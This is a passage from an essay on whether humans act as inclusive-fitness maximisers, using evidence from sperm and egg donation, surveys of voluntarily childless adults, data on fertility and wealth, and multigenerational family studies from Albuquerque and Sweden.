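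The acceptance rate also depends on how many other men apply. Imagine a country where recipients of donor sperm have 2,500 children a year. If each donor has 25, clinics need 100 new donors a year. With 2,000 suitable applicants, clinics accept 5%, and applicants average 1.25 children each. With 20,000, they accept 0.5%, and the average falls to 0.125. With 200,000, the average is 0.0125, or one child for every 80 applicants.

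The expected number of children per applicant is the number of donor-conceived births divided by the number of suitable applicants. The limit on children per donor does not affect it. If regulators reduced the limit from 25 to 10, clinics would need 250 donors a year instead of 100. Each of 2,000 applicants would then be more likely to become a donor but would father fewer children if he did, and the average would still be 1.25.

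Fitness maximisers would not all become donors, but a great many should apply. Suppose that a father spends an hour and a half a day on a child for eighteen years, or about 10,000 hours, and that applying to a sperm bank takes ten hours. A man who thinks a child is worth 10,000 hours should be willing to spend ten hours on a one-in-a-thousand chance of another. With 2,500 births to share out, men should keep applying until there are 2.5 million applicants. The exact figure means little, because the hours are invented and the calculation ignores other ways men could use the time. But it shows that fitness maximisers would keep applying until their chances became very poor.

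This is also why a low number of donors is weak evidence that few men want to donate. The clinics in this imaginary country would need only 100 donors a year even if every man there wanted to be one. The number of applicants is more informative. In Denmark, a country of fewer than six million people, 5,878 men applied to Cryos in two years, though nearly half of them then dropped out.

Clinics' efforts to attract donors are better evidence. Cryos paid accepted donors in both countries about €65 to €70 per ejaculate once the sample had passed its checks, and more if they agreed to let their children learn who they were. If many suitable men had been eager to donate, the company could have stopped paying them or even charged them. *A longitudinal study of semen quality among Chinese sperm donor candidates* describes how staff at the Henan sperm bank in China recruited volunteers through newspapers,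 magazines, social media and personal contact.

A man trying to maximise his fitness would also accept payment for sperm, because money helps people raise children. But a man who gives sperm for €70 and would not give it for free must care less about the children he can expect from it than about avoiding the trouble of a visit.

The absence of men offering to pay to donate is weaker evidence in the UK, where the law bans any unauthorised money or benefit for supplying sperm, whoever provides it. A man who tried to pay a clinic to accept him as a donor would probably be breaking the law. Cryos may also have sometimes had more Danish applicants than it could process, since 112 of the men on the waiting list were Danish. But they made up only 2% of the Danish applicants, and the company still paid its donors.

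### What donors say

Donors' own accounts mainly help test the claim that people consciously want fitness. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, a study of how rejection affects applicants, cites earlier research which found that sperm donors are motivated mainly by money, curiosity about the quality of their sperm and a wish to help, none of which is a wish for more descendants.

*Sperm and oocyte donors' experiences of anonymous donation and subsequent contact* (2011) reports a survey of 63 sperm donors and 11 egg donors, whose main reasons for donating were payment and wanting to help others. The researchers recruited them through the Donor Sibling Registry, a US-based organisation that puts donors in touch with their genetic children. All had donated anonymously and later made themselves open to contact, so they were probably more interested in these children than most donors are.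 If wanting descendants were a common motive for donating, it should have been prominent in this group. However, the sample is small, and donors may not want to admit to this motive.

The HFEA believes that the great majority of UK donors act out of altruism. Its 2022 report found that donors in England lived in areas at least as affluent as other people's, which is some evidence against the idea that poverty drives them to donate. The regulator has also argued that compensation can't be donors' motive, because their numbers have stayed about the same for years. This inference is weak because compensation for sperm donors stayed at £35 a visit from 2011 until 2024, when the HFEA raised it to £45 to make up for inflation. Steady donor numbers in those years don't show how donors would respond to a larger payment.

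The motives that donors report also explain some of their behaviour. A man who is curious about his sperm has no reason to continue once he has the result, which would explain why some of the Americans left after the test. In the Canadian model, the researchers assumed that 15% of the men who know that donors are needed are willing to donate, but only 3% come forward for screening. They based these figures on the best data they had. A mild wish to help strangers could easily produce such a gap, since a busy week or an awkward questionnaire is enough to put someone off.

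### Egg donation

Donating eggs is much more demanding than donating sperm. The woman takes hormones that make her ovaries produce more eggs than usual, then has a procedure to collect them. About a third of women who have IVF, which begins in the same way, get a mild form of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a reaction to the fertility drugs. Severe cases are uncommon. In 2024/25, UK clinics carried out more than 100,000 treatment, freezing and donation cycles and reported 67 severe or critical cases. Infection, bleeding and damage to the bowel are rare. In 2025 the HFEA's scientific advisers judged the evidence on breast cancer among egg donors conflicting and inconclusive.

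Egg donation also produces far fewer genetic children per donor than sperm donation. In 2024 about 1,660 women in the UK went through 2,400 donation cycles, and roughly 1,300 births that year followed IVF with donated eggs or embryos. That is about one birth for every two cycles, and less than one for each of the 1,570 new egg donors. These ratios are approximate because some of the eggs were donated in earlier years, but the difference from sperm donors' four or five children is too large for that to explain.

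Pacey, Lassen and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors*, studied the women who applied to the Cryos egg bank in Florida in 2018 and 2019. Only 61, or 2.5%, had eggs frozen and approved for use. Just over half failed the first check, which required applicants to be aged 18 to 30, at least five feet tall and within a set range of weight for height. About 26% dropped out, compared with 61% of men at the company's US sperm bank in the same years. Cryos paid $5,000 for each donation, or $5,500 if the donor agreed to be identifiable. A woman could donate up to six times, and the eggs from each donation normally went to one recipient, or occasionally two.

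A woman who already knows that she meets the basic requirements has a better chance of donating, about 10%, because 61 of the 603 who passed the first check went on to donate. If she donated six times and each donation led to half a birth on average, as in the UK, she would have three genetic children. Her expected number of genetic children when she applies is therefore about 0.3.

Women's reluctance to apply therefore counts less against the fitness model than men's does. The fee is also harder to interpret, since it compensates for discomfort and risk. But two donation cycles per child are still much less of a burden than pregnancy and years of care, so a woman who wanted only descendants should be keen to donate again once a clinic had accepted her. Between 1991 and 2022, UK egg donors averaged 1.4 cycles, and fewer than 1% went beyond five. Doctors may have advised some of them to stop,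 but that is unlikely to explain why so many stopped after one.

More women than men donate in the UK, although donating is easier for men and can give them more children. The main reason is that one man's sperm can supply many patients, so clinics need fewer sperm donors. But clinics import the sperm of more than half of their new sperm donors, and only about 3% of donor eggs. Eggs are harder to transport, which explains part of the difference. Even so, British women come much closer to meeting the demand for eggs than British men do to meeting the demand for sperm, which is the opposite of what we would expect from how much each gains in fitness. In Cryos questionnaires from 2020 and 2023, male and female donors gave very similar motives.

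### Do the deterrents explain it?

Defenders of the fitness model can reply that men do want descendants but that something puts them off donating. The low acceptance rate doesn't explain much. Applicants may reasonably expect to fail, since most are not accepted, but they lose little by trying, and at Cryos more men dropped out than failed. Legal limits on the number of families per donor don't explain much either. When clinics have plenty of suitable men to choose from, these limits don't change the average applicant's expected number of children, and donating to ten families would still give a man more children than almost any man could have at home.

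Loss of anonymity is a more plausible deterrent. People conceived from UK donations made since April 2005 can learn the donor's name and last known address when they turn 18. Progress Educational Trust's *How good are we at recruiting sperm donors* describes one recruitment record in which applications fell sharply after 2000 and more men dropped out, perhaps because they feared that the law would change. At Cryos, where applicants had a choice, 59% initially asked that their identity not be released.

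But anonymity does not attract as many donors as the fitness model predicts. Cryos offered it and still had to pay donors. Applicants who chose it were more likely to drop out (57%) than those who agreed to be identifiable (52%). In the UK, about 400 new sperm donors registered each year in the early 1990s, when donation was anonymous, which is close to the number of men who donate there now. And being contacted by a donor-conceived eighteen-year-old does not reduce a man's genetic contribution. It could take up his time and money or cause conflict at home, but these effects would have to be very large to outweigh the reproductive gain from several children.

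Some men may not donate because their wives or girlfriends object. Progress Educational Trust's figures fit this explanation, since 62.5% of the accepted donors had no partner and 87.5% were unmarried. But 67.5% were students, who tend to be single and short of money, which could also explain the figures. Research on accepted donors at Cryos also found that identifiable donors, who face a greater risk of a child contacting them, were more likely than the others to have a partner. A partner's objection surely stops some men, but it can't explain why single men don't donate, though some might worry about what a future wife would say.

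Many people would say, more simply, that they don't want children they will never know or bring up. This may well be why many men don't donate, but it does not support the fitness model. A man who turns down five genetic children because he would not be there to raise them cares about being a father, not only about how many copies of his genes survive. His reluctance may have evolved because, for instance, children without fathers used to fare badly. But if he still feels it when other people are eager to raise the children and able to do it well, a fixed goal of inclusive fitness does not predict his choice.

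Changes in the UK since 2006 offer a rough test of all these replies. Births from donor sperm rose from under 900 that year to over 2,800 in 2019, mainly because more single women and female couples sought treatment. Men who wanted descendants had a growing opportunity. Yet from 2012 onwards the number of men donating in the UK stayed at or a little below around 400 a year, and clinics turned to imports. This may be partly because clinics found it easier to order sperm from Denmark than to recruit at home. Men may also have been unaware of the demand. But a person pursuing a goal usually looks for ways to achieve it, and a British man could have learned of the demand by asking a clinic.

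Donors' choices at Cryos could provide a sharper test, because it let accepted donors choose which countries could use their sperm and limit how often they donated and how many children they had this way. A fitness maximiser would agree to every country and set no limits. If most donors did the same, that would be evidence for the fitness model, at least among donors, although some would do it for the money or to help as many families as possible.

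### Men who donate on a large scale

A few men do behave as the fitness model predicts, at least outwardly. In the 2011 survey, the sperm donors had donated between 1 and 950 times, with a median of 100, equivalent to about twice a week for a year. But clinics pay by the visit or the sample, so the motive for donating often may be money rather than a wish for more offspring.

Money is a less obvious explanation for men who donate outside licensed clinics. In its evidence to the parliamentary inquiry, the HFEA warned about apps, websites and social media groups through which women find donors for themselves. It also referred to a 2025 BBC report about a judge's warning over a man said to have fathered 180 children, far more than ten families in a licensed clinic would have. A man could father that many because he wanted as many children as possible, because he enjoyed being needed or admired,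 or because he sincerely wanted to help. To tell these motives apart, we would need to know whether he would give up the gratitude and attention to have still more children.

Private donation also weakens the replies about acceptance rates and legal limits. A man whom a clinic has rejected, or who has reached its limit, can offer his sperm online, where nobody has to test it or count the families. The HFEA thinks that unlicensed donation is becoming more common but has no count of the men involved, so there may be more keen donors than clinic records suggest. There would have to be far more for them to be typical of men. A judge's warning about one man with 180 children made the national news, but under the fitness model, many more men should have tried to do the same.

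## Population data: childlessness by choice and fertility by wealth

Donating sperm is an unusual way to have children, and many men may never consider it. But most people have to decide whether to start a family, and some who could have children choose not to. That choice is hard to explain if inclusive fitness is their ultimate goal.

Figures for childlessness combine people who chose it with people who did not. About 20% of western European women born around 1965 had no children by 2010. Among women born in 1975, the share was 28% in Japan and 35% in Hong Kong, according to *Evidence from Finland and Sweden*, a study of early illness and childlessness. These figures include women who tried for years to conceive and women who never found a partner. Either could happen to a fitness maximiser, so the fitness model has to explain only the people who could have had children and did not want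 them.

### Separating the people who want no children

Neal and Watling Neal (2022), in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, asked 1,500 adults in Michigan up to three questions to identify those who were voluntarily childless, or "childfree", as most of this research calls them. The first was whether they had ever had any biological, step- or adopted children. Those who had not were then asked, "Do you plan to have any biological or adopted children in the future?" Those who said no were asked, "Do you wish you had or could have biological or adopted children?" People who answered no to all three questions were classified as childfree.

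| Group | Answers | Share of Michigan adults, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Have or have had children | 49.6% |
| Voluntarily childless | No children, no plans, no wish for any | 21.6% |
| Undecided | No children, don't know if they plan any | 9.9% |
| Not yet parents | No children, plan to have some | 9.6% |
| Involuntarily childless | No children, no plans, wish they had or could have some | 5.7% |
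| Ambivalent | No children, no plans, don't know if they wish for any | 3.6% |

People without a partner are not a separate group. A single woman who still hopes to have children counts as not yet a parent, and one who has given up hope counts as involuntarily childless. In a later national study, the same researchers split the involuntarily childless into "biologically" and "socially" childless, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *More Americans are choosing to live a childfree life, study finds*.

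The categories also don't match reproductive fitness exactly. An infertile man who wants no children counts as voluntarily childless, although he could not have had genetic children anyway, and a woman who has only stepchildren counts as a parent, although they inherit none of her genes.

A more serious problem is that the third question is about what people wish now. A man who wanted children at thirty but never found a partner may no longer mind at seventy, and he would then count as voluntarily childless. Such people may be common. *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,542 childless Americans aged 50 and over, of whom 38% had wanted children at some point, 32% had never wanted them, and 25% had not been sure. Still, most of the voluntarily childless people in Michigan dated their decision to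 an age when they could probably have had children. Among those who gave an age, about 70% said they had decided before thirty, and only 13% at forty or later.

Between 2002 and 2023, the share of American non-parents under 45 who wanted no children rose from 14% to 29%, while the share planning to have children fell from 79% to 59%. These figures come from the National Survey of Family Growth, a large government survey, and appear in Michigan State University's *MSU study finds number of US nonparents who never want children* (2025). *The spatial distribution of the U.S. childfree population* (Neal and Watling Neal, 2026) used an online survey of 20,118 adults from autumn 2024, which asked almost the same three questions as the government survey. The voluntarily childless share of all adults ranged from 9.4% in Louisiana to 22% in California. The respondents came from commercial panels and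 were not a random sample, but 31.2% of the non-parents aged 18 to 44 wanted no children, close to the government survey's 29%.

The share of voluntarily childless people doubled in 21 years. A population's genes change very little in less than a generation, so something in people's circumstances or culture must have changed how many of them want children. A defender of the fitness model could treat voluntarily childless people as a minority with unfit dispositions that selection has not removed, just as it has not removed sickle-cell anaemia. That might explain a small and steady minority, but it cannot explain the doubling.

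Preferences may be able to shift even faster than that. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson* ended the constitutional right to abortion. Watling Neal and Neal (2024), in *Prevalence of childfree adults before and after Dobbs v Jackson in Michigan*, found that 21.1% of Michigan adults were voluntarily childless in two surveys before the decision and 25.9% in two surveys after it. They suggest that people became more worried about the risks of pregnancy. The study had no other state for comparison, so something else that happened in 2022 may have caused part of the rise. If their explanation is right, some people stopped wanting children when pregnancy seemed more dangerous. A fitness maximiser would also take that danger into account, but the danger would have to be very large to make having no children the best option.

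### How much the estimate depends on the question

Earlier American studies put voluntary childlessness among women at only 2.2% to 9%, partly because they defined it more narrowly. Abma and Martinez (2006), for example, required that a woman expect no children and be either able to have a child or sterile through contraception. This excludes infertile women who want no children. The narrower definition has an advantage for testing the fitness model because it picks out women whose choices reduced their fertility.

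In the Institute for Family Studies' *1 in 4*, Lyman Stone argues that few American women are childless by choice. He used General Social Survey answers about the ideal number of children. Among women over 40, only about 1% had no children and considered zero ideal, about 15% had no children but gave an ideal above zero, and another 2% to 4% gave unclear answers. Stone concludes that about three quarters of childless women past their reproductive years had wanted children. But the survey asks about the ideal number for a family, not for the respondent, so a woman who thinks two children are ideal but never wanted any herself would count as involuntarily childless. Pew's question about whether people had ever wanted children is a better guide, and the answers suggest that about a third of older childless Americans never did.

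Japan has enough surveys to measure how wording affects estimates of voluntary childlessness. Neal and Watling Neal (2024), in *Sample, time, and wording effects on estimating the prevalence of childfree adults*, collected 83 estimates from nationally representative Japanese surveys since 2000. The estimates ranged from 1.24% to 40.31%, and differences in wording, year, sex, marital status and age accounted for about 90% of the variation. Their model implies that, among single men aged 18 to 50 in 2000, about 5% would have counted as voluntarily childless if asked whether they wanted children, but about 13% if asked whether they expected to have any. A man who wants children but doubts he will marry gives different answers to the two questions. Their best estimate for 2020 is that 5.6% of all Japanese adults aged 18 to 50 had no children and wanted none, including about 9% of single men and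 11% of single women.

This is far below the figures reported in the news. Qazinform's *Most unmarried people under 30 in Japan do not want children* describes a December 2025 poll by Rohto Pharmaceutical, in which 62.6% of 400 unmarried people aged 18 to 29 did not want children. Some may change their minds, since they were young and single and many cited money or their careers. The poll may still reflect a real trend, since the figure was 44% in 2020.

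Lrytas' *Ištyrė, kodėl Lietuvoje mažėja gimstamumas* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of a representative sample of Lithuanians aged 18 to 45, in which 40% said they were not currently planning to have children. Another 11% expected to have them within a year or two, 16% at some later time, and 14% had not decided. The 40% could include people who will plan a family later, so it does not measure how many have chosen never to have children.

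Outside rich countries, hardly any married women say they want no children. Neal and Watling Neal (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of childfree people in developing countries*, used surveys from 51 countries that asked people how many children they would ideally have in their lifetime. Among women who had ever married, an average of 0.2% had no children and gave zero as their ideal. Among single women aged 15 to 29, the average was 3.3%, ranging from 0.3% in Liberia to 15.6% in Papua New Guinea.

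Most people want children, and voluntary childlessness is a minority choice even where it is most common, so critics of the fitness model should not overstate its significance. But wanting children is not the same as wanting fitness, and the reasons people give for not having children help to show the difference.

### The reasons people give

Pew asked childless people over 50, and younger ones who thought they were unlikely to have children, which of several reasons for not having them were major. People could choose more than one.

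| Major reason | Aged 18 to 49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Just don't or didn't want to | 57% | 31% |
| Want or wanted to focus on other things | 44% | 21% |
| Concerns about the state of the world | 38% | 13% |
| Can't or couldn't afford it | 36% | 12% |
| Concerns about the environment | 26% | 6% |
| No right partner | 24% | 33% |
| Don't really like children | 20% | 8% |
| Bad experiences in their own family | 18% | 11% |
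| Infertility or other medical reasons | 13% | 15% |
| Partner doesn't or didn't want children | 11% | 10% |
| It just never happened | Not asked | 39% |

In the younger group, 64% of women and 50% of men said they just didn't want children. In *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, the sociologist Cohen (2026) reexamined Pew's data and concluded that personal preferences are the main reasons and that environmental worries matter much less.

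Some of the other answers are easier to reconcile with the fitness model. Someone who cannot afford a child now might have more surviving children by waiting. This is one side of the quantity–quality trade-off, between the number of children and each child's resources, survival or later reproduction. Testing whether small families lead to more descendants requires multigenerational data. But the trade-off cannot justify having no children, because someone with no children will have no grandchildren.

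Not having found the right partner is a common explanation for childlessness. In the Lithuanian survey, the lack of a suitable partner was the most frequent psychological reason for not having children, at 22%. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) reports that in Japan's 2021 National Fertility Survey, single people aged 25 to 34 most often said they had not married because they had not met the right person, with freedom and hobbies also among the main reasons. A fitness maximiser might also wait for a good partner, who would help to raise children, but would lower the required standard as the years passed. A woman maximising her fitness who found nobody suitable would turn to donor sperm if she could. A person who stays childless rather than settle for the wrong partner must want a good relationship for reasons other than the children it would produce.

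Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, tested this more directly in a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults. The survey included an experiment that randomly varied descriptions of possible lives to estimate how much respondents thought each feature adds to a life. Never-married, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought that a fulfilling relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to life satisfaction than children would. They thought children would improve life only if they had a fulfilling relationship, and would make it worse otherwise. If fitness were the ultimate goal, people would value a relationship mainly as a means to children, but these respondents valued relationships far more than children.

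The experiment has limits as evidence about goals. People sometimes pursue things they do not expect to make them satisfied, and these respondents were judging a life they had not tried. Parents who had married thought children did add to satisfaction. They may have wanted children more to begin with, or come to value them after having them.

Childless people also do not seem to feel they have missed life's main purpose. Watling Neal and Neal (2021), in *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)*, found no difference in life satisfaction between voluntarily childless people and parents after allowing for demographic differences. In Pew's older group, 35% often worried about having enough money and 26% about who would care for them, but only 11% about having someone to carry on their values and traditions.

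Voluntarily childless people deny that reproductive fitness is their goal, and they don't pursue it either. A defender of the as-if reading could follow Alexander and attribute these denials to self-deception, but the behaviour is consistent with the denials, so there is no hidden striving for self-deception to explain.

### Could nieces and nephews make up the difference?

Some people may forgo children of their own to help a brother or sister have more. Suppose a woman who would have had two children has none. She loses 2 × 1/2 = 1 in inclusive fitness, and needs four extra nieces or nephews to make up for it (4 × 1/4 = 1). If her only sister would have had two children without help, the sister must have six.

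Doubts about paternity can make it somewhat better for a man to trade children of his own for extra nieces and nephews. If a husband is the father of his wife's child with probability p, his expected relatedness to that child is p/2. In the usual model, he and his sister certainly share a mother but share a father only with probability p², so his expected relatedness to her child is (1 + p²)/8. When p is 1, these values are 1/2 and 1/4. When p is 0.5, they are 0.25 and about 0.16, so he would need 3.2 extra nieces and nephews to replace two children of his own. On average, he is more closely related to his sister's child than to his wife's only when p is below 0.268.

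Rogers (2013), in *Genetic relatedness to sisters' children has been underestimated*, argues that this model underestimates how closely men are related to their sisters' children. For example, two siblings might share a father who is not their mother's husband. His correction matters most in societies where men have little confidence in paternity. It does little to explain why people choose to have no children in societies where most men can be fairly sure which children are theirs.

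Help can also raise inclusive fitness by keeping existing children alive. *Close and more distant relatives are associated with child mortality risk*, a study of historical Finland, explains that relatives' help may save lives because human children depend on others for many years and mothers often have several dependent children at once. But an aunt would have to save several children to make up for having none of her own. Suppose a third of children die young and her sister has six. If the aunt's help saved both of the children who would have died, she would gain 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Two children of her own, each with a two-in-three chance of surviving, would have added 2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. In rich countries today, nearly all children survive, so an aunt's help can hardly raise her inclusive fitness in this way.

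Evidence that childless aunts and uncles give more time or money to their relatives than parents do would therefore not be enough to defend the model. People without children have more of both to spare, and they may simply love their nieces and nephews. The Finnish study notes that close relatives often share interests and return favours, which gives them other reasons to help. To show that childlessness increases inclusive fitness, researchers would have to compare similar families with and without a childless helper and count the additional children who were born or survived. Some forms of religious celibacy may meet this test, but they account for few of the people who now choose not to have children.

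National birth figures provide a rough check on whether people choose childlessness to help their relatives reproduce. If they did, and it worked, more childlessness should mean more births overall. Suppose ten women each have no children instead of two, which means 20 fewer births. To make up for that loss through nieces and nephews, their siblings' families would together need 40 extra births, so total births would rise by 20.

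Stone estimates that falling rates of first births account for virtually all of the recent decline in American fertility. The rate at which mothers have further children has been stable for about fifty years, with some increase recently. Help from childless relatives might have kept that rate from falling, but there is no sign of the large increase needed to make up for the children that childless people did not have.

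### Vining on success and family size

The fitness model also has to explain how many children parents have. Irons predicted that the most successful people would have the most children. Daniel Vining, a population researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Social versus reproductive success* that the reverse is usually true in modern societies, where people with more "endowment" (wealth, success and measured aptitudes) tend to have fewer children.

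Vining found a positive relationship between success and family size only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility. Sociobiologists most often cited these cohorts in support of their theory, but in the cohorts before and after them, more successful people had fewer children. Vining then asked whether sociobiologists who study modern societies should start by measuring how selection is changing those populations, instead of assuming that people reproduce as much as they can.

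His paper drew replies in the same journal, including Richard Dawkins's "Wealth, polygyny, and reproductive success" and one by the anthropologist Mark Flinn on resources and competition for mates. Under polygyny, wealth can increase a man's number of children by giving him more wives. If law and custom limit him to one wife at a time, a rich man can have many more children than a poor man only if his wife has many more than the poor man's wife, or if he has children outside marriage or in a later one. Monogamy could therefore weaken the link between wealth and fertility even if men's desires had not changed.

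Contraception could further weaken the link between status and fertility. Pérusse tested this idea in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), using a representative sample of French-Canadian men in Québec. Men's social status was unrelated to how many children they had. Pérusse also used the men's reports of how often they had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions they would have caused without contraception. Status accounted for up to 62% of the variation in this measure.

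A calculation shows why such a measure can differ greatly from a count of births. Suppose each act of sex without contraception has a 3% chance of causing pregnancy. A man who has sex twenty times with one woman has about a 46% chance of making her pregnant. If he has sex twenty times with each of ten women, he can expect between four and five pregnancies. If he has sex two hundred times in a year with one woman, he will probably cause one pregnancy. High-status men with more partners could therefore have much higher potential fertility but no more children than other men if they and their partners used contraception.

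Pérusse concluded that evolutionary explanations remain relevant in modern societies. His results support the historical claim that selection shaped men's desires for status and sex at a time when both led to children, but they give much less support to the fitness model. Contraception did not stop these men from having children if they wanted them. If they had wanted as many descendants as possible, they would have tried to avoid contraception or looked for partners who did not use it. The results suggest that many men used high status to get sex but did not try to have children from it.

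The 62% figure needs some caution because it is the highest he obtained and depends on men's own reports of their sex lives. High-status men might exaggerate more or be more willing to talk. The numbers of children are less affected by this problem, and they show no advantage for high-status men.

### Men, women and income

Vining's inverse relationship does not hold everywhere, and later research suggests that the link between wealth and fertility differs between men and women. Nettle and Pollet found that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. They also found that British women with higher personal incomes had fewer children. Similarly, in US government data on people aged 50 and over, Pew found that childless men tended to earn less than fathers, while childless women had higher median wages than mothers.

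In Finland, the share of 40-year-olds without children has risen since the 1970s from 14% to 22% among women and from 22% to 32% among men, according to *Evidence from Finland and Sweden*. Some of these men will become fathers later, but the gap between men and women is too large to ignore. Studies that count only the children of married couples, or compare only fathers, miss most of these childless men and may make poor men look more fertile than they are.

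Suppose 35% of poor men never have children and the rest average 2.4. Poor men then average 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.56 children. If 15% of rich men never have children and the rest average 2.1, rich men average 0.85 × 2.1 = 1.79. Rich fathers have smaller families than poor fathers, yet rich men as a whole have more children. A researcher could report that wealth lowers men's fertility if the sample includes only fathers, or that wealth raises it if the sample also includes childless men.

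This is a problem for Vining's argument as it applies to men, and its direction is what Irons's theory predicts. However, the pattern could arise without men using their income to pursue fitness. Women may prefer to have children with men who earn well, which leaves poor men who want children with fewer chances to have them. Fatherhood may also raise men's income, because fathers work longer hours or because employers favour them. Among women, having children may be a cause of lower income rather than a result of it, because mothers often cut their hours or give up promotions to look after children.

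### What a correlation between wealth and children can show

The fitness model is about what people do with the resources they have. Comparing rich people with poor people is a weak test of it, because the two groups differ in many other ways, such as education and age at marriage. Money could lead people in every occupation to have more children, even if the best-paid occupations had the smallest families, perhaps because they require long training. An inverse correlation like Vining's would then hide a positive effect of money. A better test would compare people who became richer by chance, for example by winning a lottery, with people who bought the same number of tickets and lost.

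A strong positive effect in such a study would remove one objection to the fitness model, but it would not show that fitness is the goal. Many people want two or three children because they enjoy family life, and those who cannot afford as many as they want would also have more if they won a lottery. To tell the two goals apart, we must look at what people do once they have the family they want. Those who want a family will then spend extra money on a bigger house, travel or an earlier retirement. A fitness maximiser will go on having children, paying other people to raise them if necessary, until another child would no longer add to the expected number of descendants.

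The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its direction. In the invented example above, rich men average 0.23 more children than poor men. This is a clear evolutionary advantage, and it could change a population if many generations of men inherited the traits that made them rich. But it would be a very small gain from having several times the income if men ultimately wanted the money in order to have children.

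## Family and genetic data over several generations

A couple who stop at two children could still be maximising their fitness if a third child would leave them with fewer descendants in the long run. Counts of children in a single generation can't rule this out. Defenders of the fitness model can also argue that low fertility is temporary, because people who want children have more of them and selection will restore the desire. Testing either argument requires genetic data or records that span several generations.

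### When fewer children mean more grandchildren

The economist Gary Becker argued in *A Treatise on the Family* that a couple can increase their share of the next generation by having fewer children and investing more in each. This works only if better education, training and "attractiveness" improve the children's chances of surviving and reproducing enough to outweigh their smaller number. *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility* (Lam, 2003) quotes this passage as a possible way to reconcile Darwinian theory with small modern families. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, presents both this idea and the opposite view.

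The trade-off fits in one line:

Grandchildren = n × g(n)

Here n is the number of children a couple have, and g(n) is the mean number of children that those n children go on to have. A child who dies young or never reproduces counts as zero.

Suppose a couple own a small farm where land is scarce. If they have two children, both survive and inherit enough land to marry. Each has four children, so the couple have 2 × 4 = 8 grandchildren. If the couple have six children instead, two die young, two never marry because there is no land for them, and the other two have three children each. Then g(6) is 1, and the couple have 6 × 1 = 6 grandchildren, two fewer than if they had stopped at two children.

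Suppose a couple live in a rich country today. If they have two children, both go to university and have 1.8 children on average, giving the couple 3.6 grandchildren. If they have six, the children get less education and have 1.7 children on average, giving the couple 10.2 grandchildren. For the smaller family to produce more grandchildren, its two children would have to average more than 5.1 children each, three times the average in the larger family. Evidence that children from large families do a little worse in life is therefore not enough to support Becker's suggestion.

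### The Albuquerque men

In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues reported a test of this kind on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children, more than twelve, had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) add that children from large families had lower earning capacity but did not have fewer children themselves. In the formula, g(n) did not fall as n rose, so the number of grandchildren kept rising with the number of children.

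Few men have more than twelve children, so the top of that range must be based on few families. Kaplan and Lancaster describe the sample as representative of the city's men, but later researchers have criticised it as opportunistic. However, a 2001 study by Ulrich Mueller found a similar pattern in several datasets from Europe and the United States.

In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain the small families through skills and wages. They argue that hunting and gathering takes so long to learn that children in foraging societies eat more food than they produce until late adolescence. Selection therefore favoured parents who noticed how much their children gained from learning and supported them for longer when the gain was large. Among foragers, wealth consisted of food, and better-fed women conceived sooner, so more productive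 families tended to have more children without planning to.

A salary has no such effect on the body, and the returns to learning have grown. In 1958, American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education, and by 1990 more than 3.5 times as much. Child mortality had also fallen, so parents could be more confident that a child they invested in would survive. Parents respond by investing more in each child, which means they can afford fewer. A couple with 20 units to spend on children can have five at 4 units each but only two at 10.

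This theory explains small families without claiming that they increase fitness. Kaplan and colleagues see no reason to expect people to maximise fitness in conditions as new as today's. They acknowledge, however, that they ran some analyses before forming the hypotheses, and Lam objects that an explanation based on ancient preferences in modern conditions can fit almost any relationship between income and family size. These problems weaken the explanation but do not change how many grandchildren the Albuquerque men had.

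### Swedish families over four generations

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had better data, which covered women as well as men. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used hospital and census records to find how many children each person's parents had and the household's social position. They then traced descendants born by the end of 2009 through Swedish registers, so they could compare outcomes for the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents who had large and small families.

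Small families did bring social success. After adjusting for the parents' social position and the person's circumstances at birth, people from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The benefit was largest in already well-placed families, and much of it lasted for three generations, although it faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children, 1.1% among the grandchildren and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

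Small families had no such benefit for reproduction. More of the children in large families died young, but not enough to offset the larger number born. Later descendants of large families survived, married and had children at least as often as those of small families.

Goodman and colleagues also looked for the number of children that would have maximised cohort members' fitness. They counted grandchildren and great-grandchildren, then estimated how many times each person's living descendants could expect to pass on that person's genes. For example, a living grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 1/4 × 1.6 = 0.4 to the estimate. The estimates rose in a nearly straight line across the whole range of family sizes, among people from both higher and lower social backgrounds. If moderate restraint had increased fitness, the estimates would have peaked at a middling number of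 children. The cohort averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised fitness.

Social position had some of the effect that the small-family argument depends on. People whose parents had the highest status had more children than those whose parents were unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of the men with high-status parents were childless. But the difference was only about 0.16 of a standard deviation, and it disappeared in the next generation.

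By 2009, the original parents in the lower-status families had more great-great-grandchildren, because each generation had started having children earlier and the higher-status families had not finished having theirs. Goodman and colleagues warn against treating this lead as a lasting advantage. If a family line has too few children to replace itself, shorter generations may only make it die out sooner.

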